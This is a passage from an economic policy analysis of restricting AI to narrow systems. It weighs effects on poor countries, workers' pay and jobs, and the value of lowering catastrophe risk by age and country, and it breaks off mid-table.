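In Tanzania, almost all the saved time goes to professional occupations, which employ fewer than 5% of workers. Poor countries also save much less time. Valued at local wages, the saved time is worth 4.2% of national income in rich countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in the poorest. The concentration may be easing, since the index that measures it fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026.

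If these figures are right, the direct losers from withdrawal in a poor country would mostly be programmers, managers and other professionals in cities. But the index leaves out much of what matters to poor people. It covers only conversations on Claude's own website, so it excludes products that other companies build on a model, such as clinical checkers and telephone services. It also records who uses AI but not who else benefits. When AI helps a Kenyan clinical officer avoid a mistake, the index counts the officer's saved time but not the benefit to the patient.

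Small samples also distort the results for poor countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides tasks that only a few people in a country asked about. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen followed over time, every remaining conversation fell into one occupational group. A few Tanzanian farmers or shop assistants who used Claude could easily drop out of the data, which would push the index towards 1.

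So the row for poor countries should be split in two. Professionals would immediately lose a tool they use themselves. Farmers, patients and pupils would lose services that others might have built for them, most of which do not exist yet. Narrow tools currently reach these groups better than general assistants do, as with the text messages sent to 38 million farmers.

### Whether general AI would leave poor countries further behind

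Some supporters of a narrow-only policy argue that poor countries would be better off without general AI, because rich countries would use it first and pull further ahead. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, develops this premise most fully.

In its model, an economy consists of tasks that either people or machines do. As AI improves, machines take over more tasks and growth speeds up, until a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. Rich countries reach that point in 15 years. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later, because labor there is cheaper and machines and loans are more expensive. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000.

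A fixed delay creates a much larger income gap when growth is fast. If two countries both grow by 2% a year and one is ten years behind, the leader is 22% richer. If they both grow by 18% a year, the leader is about five times richer. Coefficient Giving finds a similar gap: at the end of the period it considers, incomes in the developing world outside China are a fifth of what they would have been if AI had arrived there without delay.

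But both sides of that comparison include general AI. In the model, late adopters end up far richer than they would be without it, so a narrow-only policy would prevent the gap but cost poor countries an enormous amount of income. The model therefore supports the policy only if the gap is itself harmful, for instance because the countries that pull ahead use their advantage to permanently set the rules for everyone else.

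The growth figures also depend heavily on the assumption that robots take over most physical work. By the essay's own account, the conclusion matters much less if AI automates only mental tasks. Poor countries, with their many young workers, could then specialise in physical goods and sell them to rich countries. Today's AI could automate comparatively few of their jobs anyway.

Supporters of a ban need an argument that general AI would make poor countries poorer in absolute terms. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, contains points that could support one. Factory exports built on low wages have been the most reliable route out of poverty, and automation in rich countries could close it. Rulers have often improved schools and public services because they needed a productive workforce, and they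 may stop if machines do the work. AI also makes it cheaper for rulers to watch and suppress opponents.

A narrow-only policy would remove only some of these dangers. It would still allow facial recognition and robots that sew shirts, because both are narrow systems. It would do most to prevent the broad replacement of workers, which requires AI that can do nearly any job. Rethink Priorities also thinks AI is most promising for health, farming and weather, where the main thing poor countries lack is information. Narrow tools have already done well in those areas.

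A postponement could still help poor countries if they used it to prepare. In Coefficient Giving's model, cutting their delay from ten years to seven would shrink the final gap from about fivefold to about threefold. Shortening the delay would take reliable electricity, internet access, better schools and cheaper loans, none of which requires general AI. If nobody pays for them, the same gap would open a few years later, and poor countries would have gone without general assistants in the meantime.

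## Working out what workers stand to gain and lose

Coefficient Giving's model tracks the average income of countries, but automation also affects workers within each country differently. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to the same kind of system that lets a surgeon there treat more patients. Economists usually study such differences with the task model, which also helps explain why general AI could affect workers differently from narrow systems.

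### A job as a bundle of tasks

In the model closely associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a job is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters figures, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the results to the owner. When software takes over the data entry, workers lose that part of their income to whoever owns the software, a loss called displacement. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can cut prices and grow, and it then needs more of the work that people still do. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the software's output.

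In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found that new tasks always raise both demand for labour and labour's share of income. Using industry data, they attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

### Ten tasks and a hundred workers

Imagine an economy with ten tasks and 100 workers, ten to each task. Each task receives a tenth of all spending. Output is 100, and all of it goes to the workers. (Formally, output is proportional to the product of the ten task quantities, each raised to the power of one tenth.) Machines then take over some tasks and do three times as much of each as the ten workers did, while the workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

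| Tasks machines do | Output | Workers' share | Workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 80% | 119 |
| 4 | 211 | 60% | 127 |
| 6 | 279 | 40% | 112 |
| 8 | 332 | 20% | 66 |

If *s* is the share of tasks left to people, their total pay is 100 × (3*s*)^(1 − *s*). Pay rises until machines do four tasks, because the growth in output more than makes up for the workers' smaller share, and then it falls. When machines do eight tasks, workers earn a third less than they did at the start, even though the economy produces over three times as much. If machines did ten times as much as people, pay would peak later, at six tasks, and would still be 100 when machines did nine.

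The second row is roughly what a narrow system does. Suppose 20 drivers used to do the two tasks. If they find other work, as the table assumes, everyone ends up 19% better off. If they can't, output reaches only 125, the other 80 workers each earn 25% more, and the drivers earn nothing, which brings total pay back to about 100.

General AI could take tasks from many occupations at once, which would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. It could also take new tasks as they appear. Suppose machines already do eight of ten tasks when two new ones appear. For simplicity, assume that output stays at 332 and spending is split equally among the twelve tasks. If only people can do the new tasks, they do four of the twelve, and their total pay rises from 66 to 111. If general AI does the new tasks too, people do two of the twelve, and their total pay falls to 55.

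Developers must build a new narrow system for each new task, so a narrow-only policy would give workers some time before AI could take on that task. That time may not be long. If coding agents stay legal, as they would under a freeze, they could help developers build the next narrow system quickly.

### Whether new work would keep pay up

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks could protect workers from general AI. They divide work into units much smaller than the duties in a job description, such as reading a page or judging whether a result is good enough. At this level, a new job only recombines old units. Their example is the prompt engineer, who settles on a goal, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. An AI that could do every unit could therefore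 do each new job as soon as it appeared.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation arriving after 20 years and after five. Output grows up to ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse as the economy nears full automation. The collapse depends on their assumption that there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. In another of their scenarios, AI suddenly automates most mental work and wages collapse, but they recover once investment catches up. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough reserved jobs would keep wages growing. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though it would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. That gives people who live on wages an economic reason to support limiting AI to narrow systems, separate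 from any concern about catastrophe.

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, is less gloomy about pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work but that computing power remains scarce. A worker can then earn what it would cost to replace them with a machine. If the chips and energy needed to replace a plumber cost $30 an hour, the plumber can still earn about $30 an hour, however rich the owners of the chips become. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, but workers' total pay never drops below its level before general AI.

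To prove this, Restrepo imagines a zone where some workers carry on without AI and could produce as much as they used to. If the economy outside valued their work at less than that, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy has already made every change that would raise output, so work outside must pay at least as well. The argument fails if people in the zone also need things that AI companies will pay more for, such as land or energy. This probably explains most of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh. In their model, part of workers' pay depends on scarce capital that full automation can put to other uses.

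Even if total pay holds up, some workers can lose badly. In Restrepo's model, a skill earns a premium while it is the only way to do some essential task, and loses that premium once machines can do the last such task. Pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the bottleneck, but drops suddenly if chips are plentiful and AI only lacked a better algorithm. A postponement could make the drop worse, because companies might spend ten years building data centres for narrow systems, then switch them to general AI on the day the ban ended.

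### Jobs at risk in rich and poor countries

The World Bank estimates that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in low- and middle-income ones. For each job at risk, 1.3 jobs could benefit in the richer countries and 3.6 in the poorer ones. Workers in poorer countries therefore seem to lose more from a narrow-only policy.

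This could change if some workers lose their jobs to AI before others benefit from it. A background study for the Bank's report, by the Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), covers 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's employment. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* explains that people in the jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in poor countries, so employers could replace them fairly soon. Many of those whom AI could help have no reliable internet access. AI may also help them less, because people with the same job title do more routine or manual work in poor countries than in rich ones.

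The jobs at risk are also better than average. They include clerical and administrative jobs, which have often given women and young people a way into decent work. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the study warns of a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries never develop the office jobs that helped people move up in rich ones. Withdrawing general assistants would protect these jobs much more than a freeze would, since today's assistants can already do much clerical work.

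### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

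Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Only about half of that gap is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, in occupations where people use AI to help with their own work.

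Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it emerged before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI seems to be at least part of the explanation.

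*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse. In occupations that use AI heavily, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower, while employment showed no detectable change. The study estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. However, only 11 of its 321 occupations count as heavy users, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The effect was also largest among low-paid service workers, whom one would not expect chatbots to affect first.

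In *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's version of a CNBC report, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that if AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for other workers. Some of the measured gap would then come from higher pay in other jobs. The same caution applies to the 19% gap in youth employment.

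Danish records show no effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly records up to December 2024. They ruled out any change in earnings or hours larger than 2%. They also found new tasks, as the task model predicts, including overseeing AI and integrating it into the workplace. But their records end before agents could do a day's programming on their own. The Yale Budget Lab's more recent American analysis, published in October 2026, also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

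We cannot tell from a job's exposure alone whether its pay will rise or fall. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over 40 years (凤凰网 also gives their figures). The number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Autor argues that a machine may take over the expert part of a job or make the job easier for newcomers to enter, with potentially very different results. Accounting clerks who kept their jobs did well, but the total earned by all accounting clerks fell by about 5%.

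### Labour's falling share

凤凰网 reports that workers received 52.8% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947.

Workers can earn more even if their share of income shrinks. In the ten-task economy, total pay was highest when workers received only 60% of income. But American workers' real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026. It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because pay growth has slowed after an unusually fast rise during the pandemic, and recent hiring has been mainly in hotels, restaurants and health care, which lowers the average wage. Some researchers blame workers' falling share of income on decades of automation, much of it by narrow machines that the policy would allow.

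### When cheap AI becomes expensive

Displaced workers can also lose twice, first through lower pay and then through higher prices. Suppose insurers pay claims handlers $20 an hour until an AI system can do the same work for $5. The handlers look for jobs in shops and care homes, where the extra applicants push pay down to $14. The AI supplier then raises its price to $12. No jobs come back, because insurers would still have to pay a person $14. But the increase makes insurance more expensive, and the former handlers have to buy it on lower pay.

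Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, call this "double harm". In their model, a firm either adopts AI completely or not at all, so a small price rise does not bring back any of the lost work. A monopoly supplier therefore tends to raise its price until firms are about to switch back to human workers. If a government caps the charge for each use, the supplier raises its fixed access fee instead.

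The result depends on the supplier being foreign, so that its profits leave the country. That is realistic for most countries, but for the United States it is at best an approximation, justified by the profits reaching relatively few people. Workers can also avoid the second loss if the businesses they move to need skilled and unskilled staff in nearly fixed proportions.

A narrow claims-handling system would do the same damage as general AI. A freeze might reduce the harm, because rivals could catch up once the frontier stopped advancing, and competition would then push prices down. Strict licensing might increase the harm by keeping rivals out. A withdrawal would force insurers to hire people again, but Athey and Scott Morton warn that the know-how a country loses in the meantime can be expensive to rebuild.

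### Workers as customers, savers and patients

Suppose an American office worker is 56 and plans to retire at 66. General AI would cut her pay from $40,000 to $28,000 a year, and it would arrive in year 4 without the policy and in year 10 with it. The policy therefore saves her $12,000 a year for six years, or $72,000. Workers also have interests beyond their wages, which this figure leaves out.

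Against that, suppose general AI would have lowered prices by 10%, which would be worth about $3,000 a year to her, or $18,000 in all. She also has $60,000 in shares, which she sells just before the ban ends. Without the ban they would have been worth $90,000, so she loses another $30,000. She is still $24,000 better off under the policy, but she would be worse off if she had more than $108,000 in shares. Analysts who use real wages should not count lower prices separately, because real wages already include them.

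She may also die of an illness that general AI could have prevented. An average American her age has about a 7% chance of dying between year 4 and year 10. If general AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, the policy raises her risk of death by 0.7 percentage points. Many people would not accept that added risk in return for the $24,000.

Owning shares could matter much more to workers if general AI took over most tasks. When AI does eight of the tasks in the ten-task economy, workers' pay falls by 34 and the owners of machines receive 266. Workers would break even if together they owned about 13% of the machines. But the people most likely to lose their jobs often have the smallest savings, so an average for all workers would be misleading.

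### What unions have asked for

Unions have mostly sought control over how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios lets screenwriters use AI if the studio agrees, but bars studios from requiring it. That same year, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would make employers consult staff before introducing high-risk AI systems and would give workers a right to human review of important decisions.

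Some unions want to stop particular machines altogether. In 2024, the union for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts demanded a complete ban on automating the cranes, gates and lorries that move containers. The Teamsters, who represent many American drivers, backed California bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless lorry. The governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

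None of these demands amounts to a narrow-only policy, and the dockworkers and drivers want something close to the opposite. A self-driving lorry is a narrow system, so the policy would let companies replace drivers while stopping them from building general agents, which dockworkers have not had to compete with. A good safety record for driverless taxis doesn't help a taxi driver who loses work to them. The writers have more to gain, since today's best script-writing tools are general assistants, but a studio could still buy a system that only writes scripts. A union that wanted to protect its members from every kind of AI would still have to bargain over narrow systems after the policy passed.

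### Which workers would gain and which would lose

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* accepts that some form of universal income or assets would probably be necessary even without general AI. Limiting AI to narrow systems would protect some workers much more than others, and the effects depend heavily on whether the policy withdraws today's assistants or only prevents stronger ones. The following table covers pay, jobs and savings, and leaves out any gain in safety.

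| Workers | Likely effect of a narrow-only policy |
|---|---|
| Young people looking for a first office job | Gain from a withdrawal, if AI is what is holding back hiring; a freeze would only stop the pressure from growing as fast |
| Experienced staff whose skill comes from practice | Lose a useful tool under a withdrawal; gain later if general AI would have replaced them too |
| Clerks in poorer countries | Gain from a withdrawal, and less from a freeze |
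| Care, hotel and shop workers | Gain, because fewer displaced people would compete for their jobs |
| Drivers, dockworkers and warehouse staff | Little protection, because narrow systems can replace them |
| Employees of AI companies and of firms built on general assistants | Lose, most of all under a withdrawal |
| Older workers with large savings in shares | May lose more as savers than they gain in pay |

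## Estimating who gains when catastrophe becomes less likely

If a narrow-only policy made an AI catastrophe less likely, everyone alive would gain, even a lorry driver whose job it did nothing to protect, though some would gain much more than others. An analyst can work out how the gain would be divided without knowing how far the policy would lower the risk, because each person's gain is proportional to the reduction. If lowering the risk by one percentage point gives somebody six extra months of life on average, lowering it by a tenth of a point gives them 18 days.

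### One percentage point, person by person

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by one percentage point prevents 82 million expected deaths among the world's 8.2 billion people. At an average of 40 remaining years each, this saves about 3.3 billion expected life-years. These figures are averages, since the policy has a 1% chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to anyone's survival.

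One person's gain is the number of years they have left multiplied by the reduction in risk. The last column of the table is for a catastrophe in ten years rather than now, so it includes only the years a person could expect to live after that. The two patients are the same as in the estimates of delay.

| Person | Average years left | Gain if the catastrophe would come now | Gain if it would come in ten years |
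|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 60 | 0.6 years (7 months) | 6 months |
| Aged 30 | 50 | 0.5 years (6 months) | 5 months |
| Aged 80 | 9 | 0.09 years (33 days) | 6 days |
| Lung patient | 4.3 | 16 days | Under 2 days |
| Heart patient | 0.5 | 2 days | Almost none |

A 20-year-old gains about seven times as many life-years as an 80-year-old from preventing an immediate catastrophe, and about 30 times as many from preventing one ten years away, which most 80-year-olds would not live to see. Counting deaths instead of life-years misses this difference, because everyone's risk of being killed falls by the same one percentage point.

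The 82 million is an upper figure because some catastrophes would leave survivors, and one that ended human control might kill nobody at first. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. In a world of 9 billion, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. At five in nine, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point prevents about 46 million expected deaths.

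### People in countries that build no AI

Nearly 6.5 billion people live outside the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, and they account for about 65 million of the 82 million expected deaths. Many of them are young. The median age is about 18 in Nigeria and about 49 in Japan, so the average Nigerian probably has more years to lose, despite a much shorter life expectancy.

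A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction from AI as an engineer in San Francisco. She has no vote in the countries that could stop its development and almost certainly owns no shares in the companies that profit from it. She might one day get good advice from their products, but nobody asked her whether that was worth the danger. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls the externalities of the AI companies' actions "huge" and thinks that without government intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

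### Putting a money value on a smaller risk

To compare added safety with lost income, an analyst needs both in the same units. Governments usually put a dollar value on safety by using the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. It is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

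Economists get such figures from surveys, the extra pay workers receive in dangerous jobs, and what people spend on things like smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. The figure changes each year with prices and real incomes.

The EPA uses the same value of a statistical life for all Americans, whatever their age or income. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to both a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. An analyst could instead divide the $10 million by 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 per life-year. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would then gain $150,000, and an 80-year-old with 9 years left would gain $22,500. Viscusi (2023), in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, notes that adjusting for age in this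 way would roughly halve the estimated cost of Covid deaths.

### How much Jones would spend

In earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. Here he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's national output, about $85,000. But that sum covers the rest of a person's life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

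Jones adds assumptions about how much spending would lower the risk. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones varied them in 10 million simulations. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the spending ranged from useless to highly effective. In 65% of the simulations, it was worth spending at least 1% of output a year, and the average was 8.1%. These figures exclude the value of future generations. In 33% of the simulations, the best amount was zero, usually because a low risk was combined with spending that did little to reduce it. The best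 amount in the main case would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The 65% is a share of the cases Jones chose to simulate, so it is not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. The $100,000 is also a doubtful extrapolation, because estimates of the value of a statistical life come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and one percentage point is a hundred times larger. Somebody who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. Viscusi similarly notes that paying for very large reductions in risk can use up the money available. Jones's full model allows for this, since losing income hurts more as people have less left, but the simple multiplication does not.

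A narrow-only policy would also require people to give up products and treatments for safety, rather than pay for research. Jones's method can estimate how much an American gains from each percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but it cannot show that forbidding general AI is a good way to reduce that risk.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the method US agencies use for road safety. They suppose that a $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and heavy discounting, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025.

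Their calculation also shows why one country on its own may do too little. If the same 0.1-point reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, the United States would refuse to pay, because the benefit to Americans is $646 billion. That figure counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people. If a group of countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

### Why the same life counts for less money in a poor country

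The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford to pay. As Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, point out, the average American would pay nearly $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, and in a poor country that could be most or all of a year's income. Few studies have asked people in poor countries directly, so analysts usually start from an American figure and scale it down:

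local value = US value × (local income ÷ US income)^*e*

The exponent *e*, called the income elasticity, sets how fast the value falls as income falls. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses an elasticity of 1, so a country with half the income gets half the value. It starts from a US value of $13.4 million. The amounts below are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

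| Countries | Value of a statistical life | Value of one percentage point, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $0.36 million | $3,600 |
| Lower-middle-income | $1.55 million | $15,500 |
| Upper-middle-income | $3.82 million | $38,200 |
| High-income | $10.29 million | $102,900 |

A one-point reduction in risk prevents 10,000 expected deaths per million people, both in the United States and in low-income countries. Under this method, preventing those deaths is worth $134 billion for a million Americans and $3.6 billion for a million people in low-income countries. The gap also depends heavily on the elasticity, *e*, because average income in low-income countries is about one thirty-seventh of the American level. If *e* is 1.5, which Pega and colleagues use as an alternative for these countries, the value of a life there drops from $360,000 to about $60,000, and a one-point reduction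 is worth only $600 a person.

Covid deaths show how valuing lives differently by country affects a worldwide total. By the start of 2023, the United States had 17% of the world's recorded deaths but, in Viscusi's estimate, 43% of their cost ($12.7 trillion of $29.4 trillion). If he had used the American value of $11.4 million for every death, the total would have been about $76 trillion and the American share 17%.

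Using lower values makes sense in some decisions. If Malawi's government is spending Malawian taxes on safer roads, using an American value would lead it to spend money on crash barriers that its citizens would rather spend on food. AI risk is different because other people are imposing it on Malawians, who are not choosing how to spend their own money. It would be more natural to ask how much Malawians would have to receive before they agreed to bear the risk, and their income does not limit that amount the way it limits what they could pay to avoid it.

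Analysts deal with the problem in several ways. Pega and colleagues say that a distributional analysis must accompany the cost-benefit analysis, and they mention distributional weights, which give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poor person. Robinson and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with a standard set of values to see whether the conclusion changes. An analyst can also use one value for everybody, as the EPA does within the United States. Pega and colleagues estimate a world average of $3.76 million, which would make a one-percentage-point reduction in risk worth $37,600 to each person on Earth.

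Analysts of a narrow-only policy should report life-years first, since these need no adjustment for income. If the comparison has to be in money, a single worldwide value of life seems fairest for a risk that everybody shares. But to be consistent, the analyst must then give more weight to a dollar lost by a Malawian than to a dollar lost by an American. Otherwise the analysis would understate what poor people give up.

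### Lives that have not begun

All these figures count only people now alive. Including everyone who might live later can make the figures look trivial. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could live there at once. Assuming a new population every century, each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) possible lives.

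Bostrom concludes from this that safety matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor building powerful technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1% of that, or 10 million years. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay would make up for the lost time if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

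That result depends on humanity being fairly safe once it has survived AI. If every later century carried a 20% risk of extinction, people could expect only about four more centuries. Lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point would then justify roughly four years of delay, so a ten-year postponement would have to lower it by about 2.5 points. The argument also doesn't support a permanent ban. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential disaster, alongside extinction. If people could never settle other stars without general AI, forbidding it forever would be such a disaster.

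On a person-affecting view, the empty galaxies are a loss to nobody. Bostrom adds that even people born in the next few decades would not count as gainers. Almost any large policy changes when couples meet and conceive, and so which sperm fertilises which egg. Most children born 20 years after a narrow-only policy would therefore be different people from those born without it. They would owe their existence to the policy, but on this view that does not make them gainers.

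Suppose a company buries poison that will leak in 200 years. The people it kills would not have existed if the company had acted differently, so under a strict version of the view, it is hard to explain what the company did wrong. Many people who doubt that there is a duty to create happy lives would still want to object to the poison.

Bostrom thinks that even if we don't count future people, extinction would be a very large disaster, comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. But he argues that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, because people now alive can enjoy a long future only if the technology arrives before they die. Someone who counts all possible lives equally should always choose safety over speed.

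Other reasons for preventing extinction do not depend on counting extra lives. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes philosophers who think humanity is itself worth conserving, as people might think of a language or an ancient forest. An analyst who agrees has another reason to want the risk lowered, but this reason does not add anyone to the list of those who gain.

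The next table shows how much the estimated gain depends on which people are counted. The two larger populations come from *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, and the largest is an Our World in Data estimate of how many people could ever be born.

| Who counts | Number of people | Expected lives gained from one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 82 million |
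| People alive now and one more generation of the same size | 16.4 billion | 164 million |
| The next ten generations | 80 billion | 800 million |
| Everyone who could ever be born | 625 quadrillion | 6.25 quadrillion |

In the first row, young people receive most of the gain. In the last row, about one in 76 million of the people who gain is alive today, and differences between old and young or rich and poor hardly affect the total. Jones tried something close to the second row, counting one future generation and valuing each newborn's life at twice that of an average American today because a newborn has more years ahead. This raised the best level of safety spending in his main case from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

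Shulman and Thornley doubt that a democratic government could act on the last row. It would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive for a tiny reduction in risk, and most voters care only somewhat about whether future generations exist. One such sacrifice they mention is very cautious regulation of new technology, which might leave people now alive without cures for their diseases.

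## Weighing one group's losses against another's gains

People alive today could both gain and lose from delaying general AI. A ten-year wait may make its launch safer, but some people will die of other causes during those years. Whether a person gains overall depends mainly on how likely they are to survive the wait.

### The break-even point for each age

Suppose general AI would otherwise arrive now, with a catastrophe risk of *x*. A person alive today then has a chance of 1 − *x* of living to see its benefits. Under a narrow-only policy, the same person must first survive the delay, with probability *s*, and then a launch whose risk has fallen by *r*. Their chance becomes *s*(1 − *x* + *r*), which is an improvement only if

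*r* > (1 − *x*)(1/*s* − 1)

If *x* is 10%, someone with a 99% chance of surviving the delay gains only if the policy lowers the risk by more than 0.9 percentage points. For someone with a 95% chance, the threshold is 4.7 points. At 90%, removing all ten points leaves the person's chances unchanged. Below 90%, a person cannot gain even if the policy removes all the risk.

The table shows the smallest reduction, in percentage points, that would make a ten-year delay worthwhile for people of different ages. The American figures use 2024 death rates from Arias and colleagues. The Malawian figures use 2018 rates from the UN Statistics Division's *Probability of dying in the five year interval following specified age*.

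| Age now | American women | American men | Malawian women | Malawian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 8.8 | None is enough |
| 60 | 9.3 | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough |
| Age after which nobody can gain | About 61 | About 55 | About 52 | About 43 |

The cut-off for Americans, both sexes combined, is between 57 and 58. It is about 66 for Asian Americans, 53 for Black Americans, and 44 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The last figure is close to that for Malawian men. For Japanese women, the cut-off is about 69. At 2010 death rates, 12 to 14% of babies in South Sudan died before the age of ten, so a newborn there was on the same side of the cut-off as a 60-year-old American.

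The cut-off age rises with the risk from general AI, because the policy then has more risk to remove. For Americans it is about 34 if the risk is 2%, 67 if it is 20% and 78 if it is 50%. A shorter delay also raises the cut-off. If the policy delays general AI from year 4 to year 10, only the deaths in those six years count against the policy, which raises the cut-off by about five years for both men and women at the Social Security Administration's 2022 death rates.

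### Ordinary years, narrow tools and grandchildren

The formula leaves out the ordinary years of life that people would lose in a catastrophe. It counts a woman who dies in a catastrophe at 60 the same as one who dies of a stroke at 69, just before general AI arrives. Counting years of life changes the answer a good deal.

Suppose general AI adds the same number of years to the life of everyone alive when it arrives. The next table shows how many years it would have to add for a ten-year delay to reduce an average American's life expectancy, with the risk still at 10%.

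| Age now | If the policy removes the whole risk | If the policy removes half the risk |
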